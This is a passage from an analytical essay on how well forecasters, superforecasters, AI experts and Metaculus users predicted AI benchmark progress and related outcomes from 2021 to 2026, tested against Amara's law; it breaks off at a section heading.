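Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part in the Hypermind contest, expected even slower progress than the crowd did on both language benchmarks. Lifland wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's post that better software might have brought the MMLU result inside the interval, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been above Lifland's 95th percentile. Lifland missed badly on two questions but still finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 contest, slightly better than average, according to *Personal forecasting retrospective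 2020-2022*.

Machine learning researchers probably expected even less in 2021, but hardly any of them recorded a forecast. Steinhardt wrote at the time that the crowd's forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprised him, and that his own range might not have reached 50%. He thought he expected somewhat faster progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

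In 2021, another commenter pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. Few people have tried to do well on a new benchmark, so the first scores may reflect a lack of effort more than the difficulty of the problems. If so, forecasts made soon after a benchmark's release will tend to be too low, regardless of how far ahead the forecasted date is.

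### A more accurate second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of benchmark results for June 2023, which came out of a one-hour exercise with his research group (*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, 2022). A year later, he reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. Metaculus users did slightly better.

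Steinhardt's method may have helped. He listed ways models might improve on MATH, such as training on more mathematical text and better prompting for step-by-step reasoning, and could easily imagine them adding 14 points to Minerva's score. But his median forecast was above even the actual score of 69.6%, which was about 19 points higher than Minerva's, so he seems to have left room for improvements he could not name. Some did occur, such as larger models also training on more data, which he had forgotten to consider.

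The Hypermind forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt to enter their second-round forecasts. Their range for MATH contained the result, but their range for MMLU was again far too low. Steinhardt had pointed out in July 2022 that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, should already give about 74.2% on MMLU, yet Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was lower.

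Steinhardt had expected AI researchers to do worse than professional forecasters, but they did better. He suspected that the pessimism he had heard in 2021 came partly from casual hallway conversations, and that researchers who wrote down numbers for a small reward thought harder. Those who volunteered may also have been better at forecasting than those who didn't. Two good forecasts by one researcher are weak evidence that, after a large surprise, people can correct their underestimates of progress one year ahead.

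### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The second tournament was much larger and mostly about subjects other than AI benchmarks. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other global risks. They forecast alone and then in teams, over four stages. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

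By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
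| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the first three rows are chances of scoring at least that high, the actual results fell at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts, and at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts'. Both groups forecast too low on all three benchmarks, but the QuALITY result was close to the middle of the experts' range. Few AI experts took part, and only five and nine of them answered two longer-range AI questions, so replacing one or two people could have noticeably changed the experts' figures.

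The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were much worse. Steinhardt reports that when Minerva had just reached 50%, or was about to, they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024. Many had apparently not heard of Minerva. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, and at least one participant cited the Hypermind results as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The final forecasts were still too low, even though participants had had time to take Minerva into account.

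Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists the poor record of earlier AI predictions among the reasons teams gave for expecting advanced AI to arrive late, along with Kurzweil's mistakes, limited training data and the cost of continuing current trends. Some participants had therefore adjusted for overestimates of progress in famous public predictions. Adjusting toward slower progress would have made their benchmark forecasts worse.

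### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the best high-school students. In July 2025, less than three years after the forecasting tournament closed, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for a gold medal. After Minerva's results came out, the Metaculus forecast of the wait for such a result had fallen from about ten years to about seven, still more than twice the actual wait.

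A medal is a noisy measure of ability, because the difficulty of the problems varies from year to year. The research group Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that five of the six problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With a less favourable set of problems, the models might have missed gold in 2025 and won it a year later. This variation matters for a question about one year, but much less for forecasts that were wrong by several years. If AI could already solve problems as hard as those five before the contest, the forecasters had underestimated its mathematical ability whether or not it won a medal.

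### Too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture

The same tournament also produced large overshoots. Participants forecast the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air that year.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
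| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters expected hydrogen to cost 40% less than it did, and they expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was. But they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks over a similar horizon of about two years. The length of the horizon alone therefore cannot determine whether people overestimate or underestimate technological progress.

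The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so this may reflect a general tendency to be optimistic about one's own field. The planning fallacy would lead to a similar bias. But if AI experts have that tendency, progress on these benchmarks was fast enough that their forecasts were not too optimistic.

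Another difference between the fields, which may matter more, is that a laboratory can set a benchmark record with one model, while cheap hydrogen and large-scale carbon capture need factories, electricity and customers. The hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts are therefore closer to deployment forecasts, and their overshoots at two years are consistent with what Amara's law predicts for deployment. The tournament cannot show whether people overestimate deployment in general or were just too hopeful about these two climate technologies.

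### Why simple rules did so well

Individual participants did no better overall than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual participants by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat trend extrapolation.

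The no-change rule predicts AI benchmarks poorly. A record score cannot fall, so a forecast of no change is either exactly right or too low. In 2021, the rule would have predicted 6.9% on MATH for every deadline up to 2025. It can therefore score well over 38 varied questions while failing completely on the few about AI.

The organisers found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant, between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of several existential risks by 2100. The mixture of subjects may help explain this, since someone who expected all technologies to advance quickly would have gained points on MATH and lost them on hydrogen. The differences in skill were also small. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate groups of participants, while members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

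Long-run risk estimates also depend on things that no benchmark measures, such as whether people could keep control of very capable AI. Two people could agree on next year's MATH score and still disagree widely about the risk from AI by 2100. The results therefore give little reason to trust the most accurate participants' long-run forecasts more than anyone else's.

### One technology, four surprises

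Language models produced the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and they also won the 2025 Olympiad medals. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. If Olympiad gold by 2025 guaranteed benchmark results this good, the chance would be 2.3%, or about one in 43. For the experts, the same calculations give about one in 500 and one in 12.

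The true figures lie between these extremes, probably closer to the second. Even then, the superforecasters' results are hard to attribute to bad luck. Bad luck could explain the experts' results, because a group with good judgement could expect a surprise of that size fairly often.

The Hypermind results add some evidence because they include an earlier surprise. Forecasters in 2021 did not foresee Minerva, and forecasters in late 2022, who could have known about it, still underestimated its successors. Two underestimates in a row are stronger evidence than one, but both involve language models over about four years, and the errors on the two vision benchmarks in 2022 were small and in opposite directions. Together the tournaments show that most forecasters underestimated language models in the early 2020s at horizons of one to four years, but not that people usually underestimate AI.

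### What the 2030 questions could settle

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts were made. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The median forecast was 1% among superforecasters and 9% among AI experts. Other questions cover American spending on computer research, the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and software's share of the US economy, so the group will test forecasts of economic effects as well as of capability.

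The participants also forecast when a single AI system would meet four requirements: passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answering questions expertly in many fields, solving interview-level programming problems, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a median of 2060, with a 90% interval starting in 2035, and AI experts gave a median of 2046, with an interval starting in 2029. If such a system appears by 2030, it will arrive well before the superforecasters' interval starts, but its absence by then would not test either group's median.

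The 2030 forecasts for MATH and MMLU will be less useful because models are already so close to the maximum score that these forecasts can hardly turn out too high. Participants made them at the same time as their 2024 forecasts, which would normally make them ideal for comparing horizons. This problem is common, since Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

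Training costs have no such ceiling. Experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100–180 million, which now looks far too low. By 2023, Cotra and Piper thought a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025. The experts had started with much higher figures than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, which seems to have made their forecasts less accurate. They were partly persuaded by arguments that costs had been stable and that companies could not keep increasing them.

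Hydrogen and carbon capture will give the cleanest comparison, because participants forecast both quantities for 2024 and for 2030. If the 2030 forecasts also prove too optimistic, participants will have erred in the same direction at both two and eight years. Forecasts for 2030 that prove too pessimistic would instead fit Amara's claim that people overestimate change in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, though not for AI.

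## The AI questions on the prediction platform Metaculus

On Metaculus, thousands of people forecast the same questions and can revise their forecasts while a question is open, which can be for decades. Researchers can score the resolved questions and track how forecasts on the unresolved ones have changed. Nearly all the AI questions that anyone has scored covered no more than about two years, so they are a much better test of the short-run overestimate in Amara's law than of the long-run underestimate.

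### How Metaculus combines forecasts and settles questions

On a yes-or-no question, forecasters give a probability. On a question about a number or a date, they spread their probability over a range of values. Metaculus combines the answers into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It also calculates a "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to forecasters with good track records and makes the result more extreme, to compensate for common cognitive biases.

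Each question has written rules for deciding the answer. Our World in Data (2023) reproduced part of the rules for one of the best-known questions, which asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. The developers have to demonstrate that a system meets the criteria or credibly state that it can. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote. The answer is the date someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the vote comes later.

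### Seventeen expected, eleven happened

In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021), Dillon scored 64 AI questions. Dillon used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through the time each question was open, to avoid counting forecasts made once the answer was obvious.

Of the 64 questions, 41 asked whether some development would happen by a certain date. The community's probabilities added up to about 17.5 developments, but only 11 happened. If the outcomes were independent, unbiased forecasters would see 11 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. The outcomes probably weren't independent, which makes the result less surprising. All of these questions had horizons of less than a year, with a median of 77 days, so the overshoot fits the first half of Amara's law.

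This did not show up in the Brier score. The community scored 0.2027 on these questions, almost the same as the 0.2032 expected if its probabilities had been perfectly calibrated.

Another 16 questions had numeric answers. Eight outcomes showed faster progress or less safety than forecast, which Dillon counted together, and eight showed slower progress. Only two outcomes fell inside the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have. The forecasters were too sure of their numbers, but their errors did not consistently favor one direction.

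The last seven questions were about when an event would happen. Metaculus had 41 such questions, but the other 34 events hadn't happened yet. Because of this censoring, the seven resolved questions misleadingly suggest a large undershoot, with six of the events coming earlier than the median forecast. The community had given 11 of the 41 events at least a 25% chance of happening by then. Even using the lowest probability in each of Dillon's bands, almost six of those 11 should have happened, and four did. So the date questions also lean slightly towards overshoot, although Dillon thought one more event should perhaps have been counted as having happened.

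Dillon thought all this was weak evidence of overshoot. The person who wrote many of the unresolved questions had told Dillon that up to 40 overdue ones would soon be resolved, but 18 months later they had not been. If people are slower to resolve a question when nothing has happened, the true overshoot may have been larger.

Metaculus published a review of its AI forecasts in 2023, partly to answer a claim that they were close to chance. The review covered 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 about numbers or dates. On the yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction 0.182, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Metaculus scored the other questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. On these, the community prediction scored 0.096 and the Metaculus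 prediction 0.103, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly. The Metaculus prediction probably did worse than the community prediction on these questions because it makes forecasts more extreme, which hurts when the ranges are already too narrow.

These scores show that the forecasts were useful, but squared errors don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. Metaculus also averaged each score over the whole time a question was open, which mixes forecasts made at different horizons. It said that too few questions had resolved since Dillon's analysis to check whether the community was still too optimistic.

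### Opposite errors in one tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with cash prizes. Hypermind put the same questions to its own forecasters, but Prieto analysed only the Metaculus answers. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved unambiguously. For each of these, Prieto took the Metaculus prediction when the question closed and calculated the percentile of the predicted distribution at which the outcome fell. A percentile above 50% means the forecast was too low.

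Prieto used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the percentiles were evenly spread. The test measures the largest gap between the actual spread and an even one. The gap was small enough to be due to chance, so the 69 questions together showed no evidence of bias.

But the questions fell into four categories with different errors. Averaging the percentiles that Prieto published for each question gives:

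| Category | Questions | Average outcome percentile | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63% | Undershoot |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37% | Slight overshoot, could be chance |
| Computing power | 10 | 24% | Overshoot |
| Number of research papers | 17 | 23% | Overshoot |

Most of the high percentiles came from the benchmark questions and most of the low ones from the other categories, so the combined percentiles looked evenly spread, as an unbiased forecaster's would be. In *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, Hobbhahn (2022) had scored the forecasts on 22 early questions in the same four categories and judged them generally decent.

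Prieto thought the results were consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind. That would mean forecasters underestimated capability and overestimated deployment. However, Prieto doubted that some of the measures had much to do with AI. Several computing questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics processors, the chips that AI developers use. The number of papers published over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the forecasts also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

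The largest error had little to do with AI either. Forecasters expected the best graphics processors to deliver about three times as much performance per dollar in January 2022 as they did. Prices had risen sharply because of supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Forecasters showed the reverse of exponential-growth bias when they predicted paper counts, because they expected exponential growth to continue and it slowed. For 2021 they expected about 9,600 new papers on language processing, and researchers posted about 8,100.

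### The same forecasts sorted by horizon

Prieto also found no link between log scores and the time from a question's closing to its resolution, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one. The 95% interval for the change in score was −0.002 to 0.002 a day. Over the 550 days between the shortest horizons and the two-year ones, that allows a rise or fall of up to 1.1, which is more than the average score of 0.701.

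More importantly, log scores don't distinguish forecasts that are too high from ones that are too low. Suppose forecasters give the same bell curve, centred on 50, for a short-term question and a long-term one. If the short-term outcome is 40 and the long-term outcome is 60, both forecasts get the same score, although the first was too high and the second too low. A tournament made up of such questions would fit Amara's law perfectly but show no link between log score and forecast horizon.

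The outcome percentiles do show direction. The table sorts them by horizon, with the number of questions in brackets. The tournament included questions with horizons of more than six years, but the horizons of the 69 that had resolved ranged from four months to just over two years.

| Category | 4 to 10 months | About 1 year | About 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 77% (11) | 65% (10) | 47% (11) |
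| Economic indicators | 54% (5) | 40% (2) | 8% (3) |
| Computing power | 21% (4) | 6% (2) | 37% (4) |
| Number of research papers | 34% (6) | 20% (6) | 13% (5) |
| All questions | 54% (26) | 43% (20) | 33% (23) |

In every category except computing power, the forecasts shifted towards overestimation as the horizon grew, the opposite of what Amara's law predicts. For example, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores a few months ahead but showed almost no bias at two years.

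For benchmarks, this probably reflects the questions more than how people imagine the future. A percentile measures how surprising the outcome was to forecasters rather than the size of their error. On COCO, a test of finding objects in images, they expected almost no change from the existing record in the four months to June 2021. Their range was so narrow that an error of 1.3 points put the outcome at the 97th percentile. Their forecast for January 2022 was 4.4 points too low, but that outcome was only at the 93rd percentile.

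At two years, some forecasts were too high because researchers had apparently stopped competing on those benchmarks. The record on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.94% in both June 2021 and February 2023, but forecasters had expected it to reach 91.9% by the later date. The record on WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries, did not change either. Five of the 11 two-year benchmark questions also excluded models trained on extra data, which ruled out many of the strongest. Two of the 32 benchmark questions, about the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, had outcomes at the bottom of the permitted range, so their percentiles mean little. Without these two questions, the benchmark averages are 77%, 73% and 52%.

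A simpler problem with the economic questions is that one event can affect the outcomes of several. Two of the three questions with two-year horizons were about technology companies' share prices, and the stock market fell in 2022.

Another Metaculus tournament asked people for forecasts one and three years ahead, and published them in February 2023. For the most computation used to train an AI model, the public forecast was roughly four times too low for 2023 and seven or eight times too low for 2025. For the speed of the fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 list, it was slightly too high for 2023 and about two and a half times too high for 2025. Both errors grew in the same direction between one and three years, as they would if the forecasters had simply misjudged the rates of growth. The opposite directions of the two errors also support Prieto's doubt that supercomputer rankings are a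 good measure of AI.

### Accuracy at longer range

Studies of Metaculus questions on all subjects have more data, but most measure only the accuracy of forecasts, not the direction of their errors. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, examines how accuracy varies with range on Metaculus and PredictionBook. Across all forecasts, those made closer to resolution were more accurate on Metaculus but not on PredictionBook. Forecasts on short-range questions were not clearly more accurate than those on long-range questions on either site. Within a single question, forecasts on both sites became more accurate as resolution approached.

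Comparing earlier and later forecasts on the same question is the most informative, because it holds the question's difficulty constant. It shows that people learn as an event approaches, but not whether their earlier forecasts were too high or too low.

Dillon's larger study, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, did look at direction. It found the same bias towards "yes" on Metaculus as on PredictionBook, and the bias again seemed to grow with the horizon. This is the opposite of Amara's law, though "yes" doesn't always mean more technological progress. The rewards Hoga and Lehmann describe for predicting early events could account for some of the bias.

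Hardly any of this evidence covers long-run forecasts. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions, on any subject, with forecasts that could be scored five years before resolution. More recent work is mostly about a different subject. *AI forecasting in 2026* summarises 11 Metaculus analyses from October 2024 to May 2026, which are largely about how well AI systems forecast. The platform's best human forecasters still outperformed the AI systems.

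### The moving date for general AI

The question about weakly general AI has been open since January 2020. To qualify, a single system must be able to pass an easy version of the Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and explore every room in *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the community forecast was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 around mid-2022 and January 2026 in July 2023.

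*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) had not resolved by the end of January 2026. Its median forecast had already moved to May 2027 by July 2025, and in late October 2025 the question page showed 17 October 2027. In mid-2026 the question was still open, and Metaculus showed 3 September 2027.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick said language models had met every criterion except the video game. However, Mollick credited three different models, and the rules require one system to meet every criterion. The video game criterion may remain unmet more from lack of interest than lack of ability, because few laboratories have a reason to make their best language model play a game from the 1980s.

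If a system meets the criteria in September 2027, the forecasts will seem to be a clear example of Amara's law. The 30-year forecast from 2020 and the 20-year forecast from 2022 will each have been about four times too long, while the two-and-a-half-year forecast from 2023 will have been too short. But ChatGPT came out between the second and third forecasts. People who expected too little of AI before its release and too much afterward would produce the same pattern, whatever they think about near and distant events in general.

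The fall from 2042 to 2026 suggests that the earlier forecast was too late, but the revision test requires probabilities. If in 2022 the community had given weakly general AI a 10% chance of arriving by January 2026, an unbiased forecast would have had at most a one-in-five chance of ever rising to 50%. If the community had given it a 25% chance, the limit would have been one in two.

The later slippage is even easier to misread. In July 2025 the community gave a 25% chance that the event would happen by the end of 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. If we draw straight lines between those points, a forecaster who learned only that the event had not happened by mid-2026 should have moved the median to about 2029. The community moved it only four months, to September 2027, so other news must have made people expect faster progress even though the date slipped.

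Metaculus has a second question with more demanding criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The community has revised its forecast both earlier and later. The table shows the forecast on four dates. The last column estimates the chance the community gave to general AI by 13 October 2028, again using straight lines between the published points.

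| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Chance by October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 32% |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 39% |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 25% |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 30% |

In late 2026 the question was still open and the median was 15 April 2030, 11 days later than in February 2025. In between, the median moved more than three years later and then back. FutureSearch observed that Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved their dates later over 2025, so the Metaculus community was probably reacting to news that also persuaded others.

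These revisions show no steady drift, so they give no sign of an undershoot or an overshoot. The squared changes in the last column add up to about 0.027, while the uncertainty, p(1 − p), fell by only about 0.008. On average the two should be equal, so the community may have reacted too strongly to each round of news. Three revisions are far too few to be sure, and the community also changed, growing from about 1,400 forecasters in December 2024 to 1,900 in 2026.

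## Surveys, panels and scenarios with forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Most of the scored Metaculus forecasts resolved before language models were widely used. People who made forecasts at the end of 2024 or later had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many of them knew that earlier forecasters had underestimated such models. Some of them still underestimated AI progress, but others now overestimated it.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

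AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The 421 respondents forecast the best score that AI would reach on each of five benchmarks by the end of 2025. Most of them had heard about the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter.

Epoch AI and the organisers reviewed the results together. Of the respondents, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it an even chance by 2047. This group should have been especially likely to overestimate AI progress in 2025.

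RE-Bench contains seven open-ended machine learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and Cybench contains 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. OSWorld tests AI systems on simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath contains several hundred very hard mathematics problems.

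| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Signed error | Signed error in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | does not apply |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | +7 points | +0.55 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points | −1.03 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −13 points | −0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | −1 point | −0.03 |

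The median forecast was too high on one benchmark, too low on two and nearly exact on two. For each benchmark, between 127 and 149 respondents also gave an optional range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it. The respondents who gave ranges may have been the more careful forecasters, but their ranges were still far better calibrated than those in the 2021 Hypermind contest, where both language results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals after one year.

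Some of the results are uncertain. The RE-Bench score is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were forecasting scores on a somewhat different test.

An outdated baseline partly explains the large error on Cybench. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%. According to Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, the organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The respondents' forecast of 62% was a gain of 1.1 in log odds over 35%. The same gain from 45% would have led to a forecast of 71%, which was still 11 points too low. Many respondents also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since these would attract scrutiny.

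Respondents also underestimated how soon OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make weapons such as pathogens. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, whereas the forecasts implied about 1.6. This is weak evidence of bias because, if the questions were independent, all three would happen about 12% of the time even with accurate probabilities. The weapons result is also debatable. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that nobody could settle that question any more because OpenAI had replaced its rating system.

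### How o3 changed the forecasts

About three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a FrontierMath score of about 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 11% before the announcement, which was about 30 points too low, and about 51% after it, which was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was so close to the actual result largely because of how many people happened to answer before and after the announcement.

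Both groups forecast about a year ahead, so the horizon cannot explain why they erred in opposite directions. The people who answered later seem to have overreacted to one result. An Epoch AI researcher admits to the same mistake, having expected in May 2025 that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by December. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows a median of 65.7% from 15 forecasters, 25 points too high.

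Respondents who started from 24% also had a misleading starting point. OpenAI had measured that score itself, but Epoch AI's own tests determined the answer to the question, and o3 scored at most 18.7% on those. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have given the model more computing power or better software, or used a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). A five-point gap at the start could account for half or more of the later group's overshoot.

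Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, registered forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra found them somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 exceeded expectations almost at once. Cotra's forecast of AI companies' revenue was much too low. Cotra noted that people are usually said to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating practical use.

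A very good forecaster with a strong interest in AI slightly overestimated most capabilities one year ahead, as Amara's law predicts, but the respondents as a whole did not. People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups scored about equally well, with no statistically significant difference.

### A panel that forecasts several dates at once

Unlike the AI Digest survey, which had only one target date, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) usually asks each member about two or three dates, so its forecasts can be used to compare short horizons with long ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament, has surveyed the panel regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as prominent computer scientists, economists, staff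 of AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

The table gives the experts' median forecasts for four questions, except for the first near forecast, which is an upper limit inferred from one panelist's account.

| Question | When the panel answered | Near forecast | Far forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Summer 2025 | Probably below 32% at the start of 2026 | 75% at the end of 2030 | 40.7% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
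| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | November–December 2025 | 14% in 2026 | 33% at the end of 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours long at the end of 2026 | 8 hours long by 2030 | 3.1 hours long on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize problem | August–September 2025 | 10% chance by 2027 | 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

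The near and far forecasts were both too low for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium Prize problems, and both will almost certainly be too low for the length of software tasks. None of the four questions fits the pattern Amara's law predicts, in which near forecasts are too high and far forecasts are too low.

### Checking the FrontierMath versions

The date of Todd's short-run forecast for FrontierMath is unclear. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reports having forecast 32% "by the end of 2026" and 97% in 2030, and having been more optimistic than most. But the panel's FrontierMath question covered only 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031, so the 32% was probably for 1 January 2026. If so, it was 9 points too low, or 0.4 in log odds. If Todd did mean the end of 2026, it was at least 62 points too low.

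Most panelists probably expected even less than 32%, although they had been told that the best score was already 19%. Half a year earlier, the AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for nearly the same date. The panel's forecast was worse despite more recent information and a shorter horizon. The difference between the two groups matters more here than the horizon.

The benchmark also changed on 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the three tiers that the panel was forecasting and removed five more. The 94% score from September 2026 is therefore presumably for the corrected version, while the 40.7% from 2025 is for the old one.

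Under the panel's rules, the Forecasting Research Institute should settle the question using the problems as they stood in April 2025, even if it has to pay someone to test models on them. This could reverse the verdict on the experts. If every error made the recorded answer wrong, a model that solved all the problems correctly would have scored only about 57% on the old version, and the forecast of 75% for 2030 would have been too high. The true limit was probably higher, since some errors may have affected only the wording. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, found that models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once, although none had got more than 29% right in a single run.

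But the panelists were presumably trying to forecast mathematical ability, not how often a model would reproduce someone else's mistakes. If so, the corrected version is the fairer test, and 75% was already at least 19 points too low, or 1.7 in log odds, with more than four years to go. The public's median forecast for 2030 was only 50%. Around the start of 2026, Cotra also guessed too low, predicting a best score of about 80% at the end of the year. At the same horizon, Cotra had been too optimistic about most benchmarks in 2025.

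### Fifteen hard programming problems

The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro look just as bad, but the test is much less precise because the scores can't all be compared on one fixed set of problems. The problems come from programming contests, and the organisers keep adding new ones so that models cannot have seen the answers in training (Zheng 2025, *LiveCodeBench Pro*).

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, shortly after the survey closed, on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The experts had expected that score at the end of 2030. Todd gives a figure of 53% by the end of 2025, probably for a different model or set of problems.

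A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard section contained only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 later solved five, or 33%, but with so few problems that score is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The panel was also forecasting the best score on any set of problems, so a model that gets lucky with one set raises the record permanently. Such luck makes almost any forecast of a typical score look too low.

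Still, the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems out of 15, and luck alone is unlikely to raise that to five, let alone eight. The experts could also have allowed for the best score being lucky in their forecast. The error for 2030 can only grow, since later sets of problems cannot lower the best score.

### Software tasks of three hours

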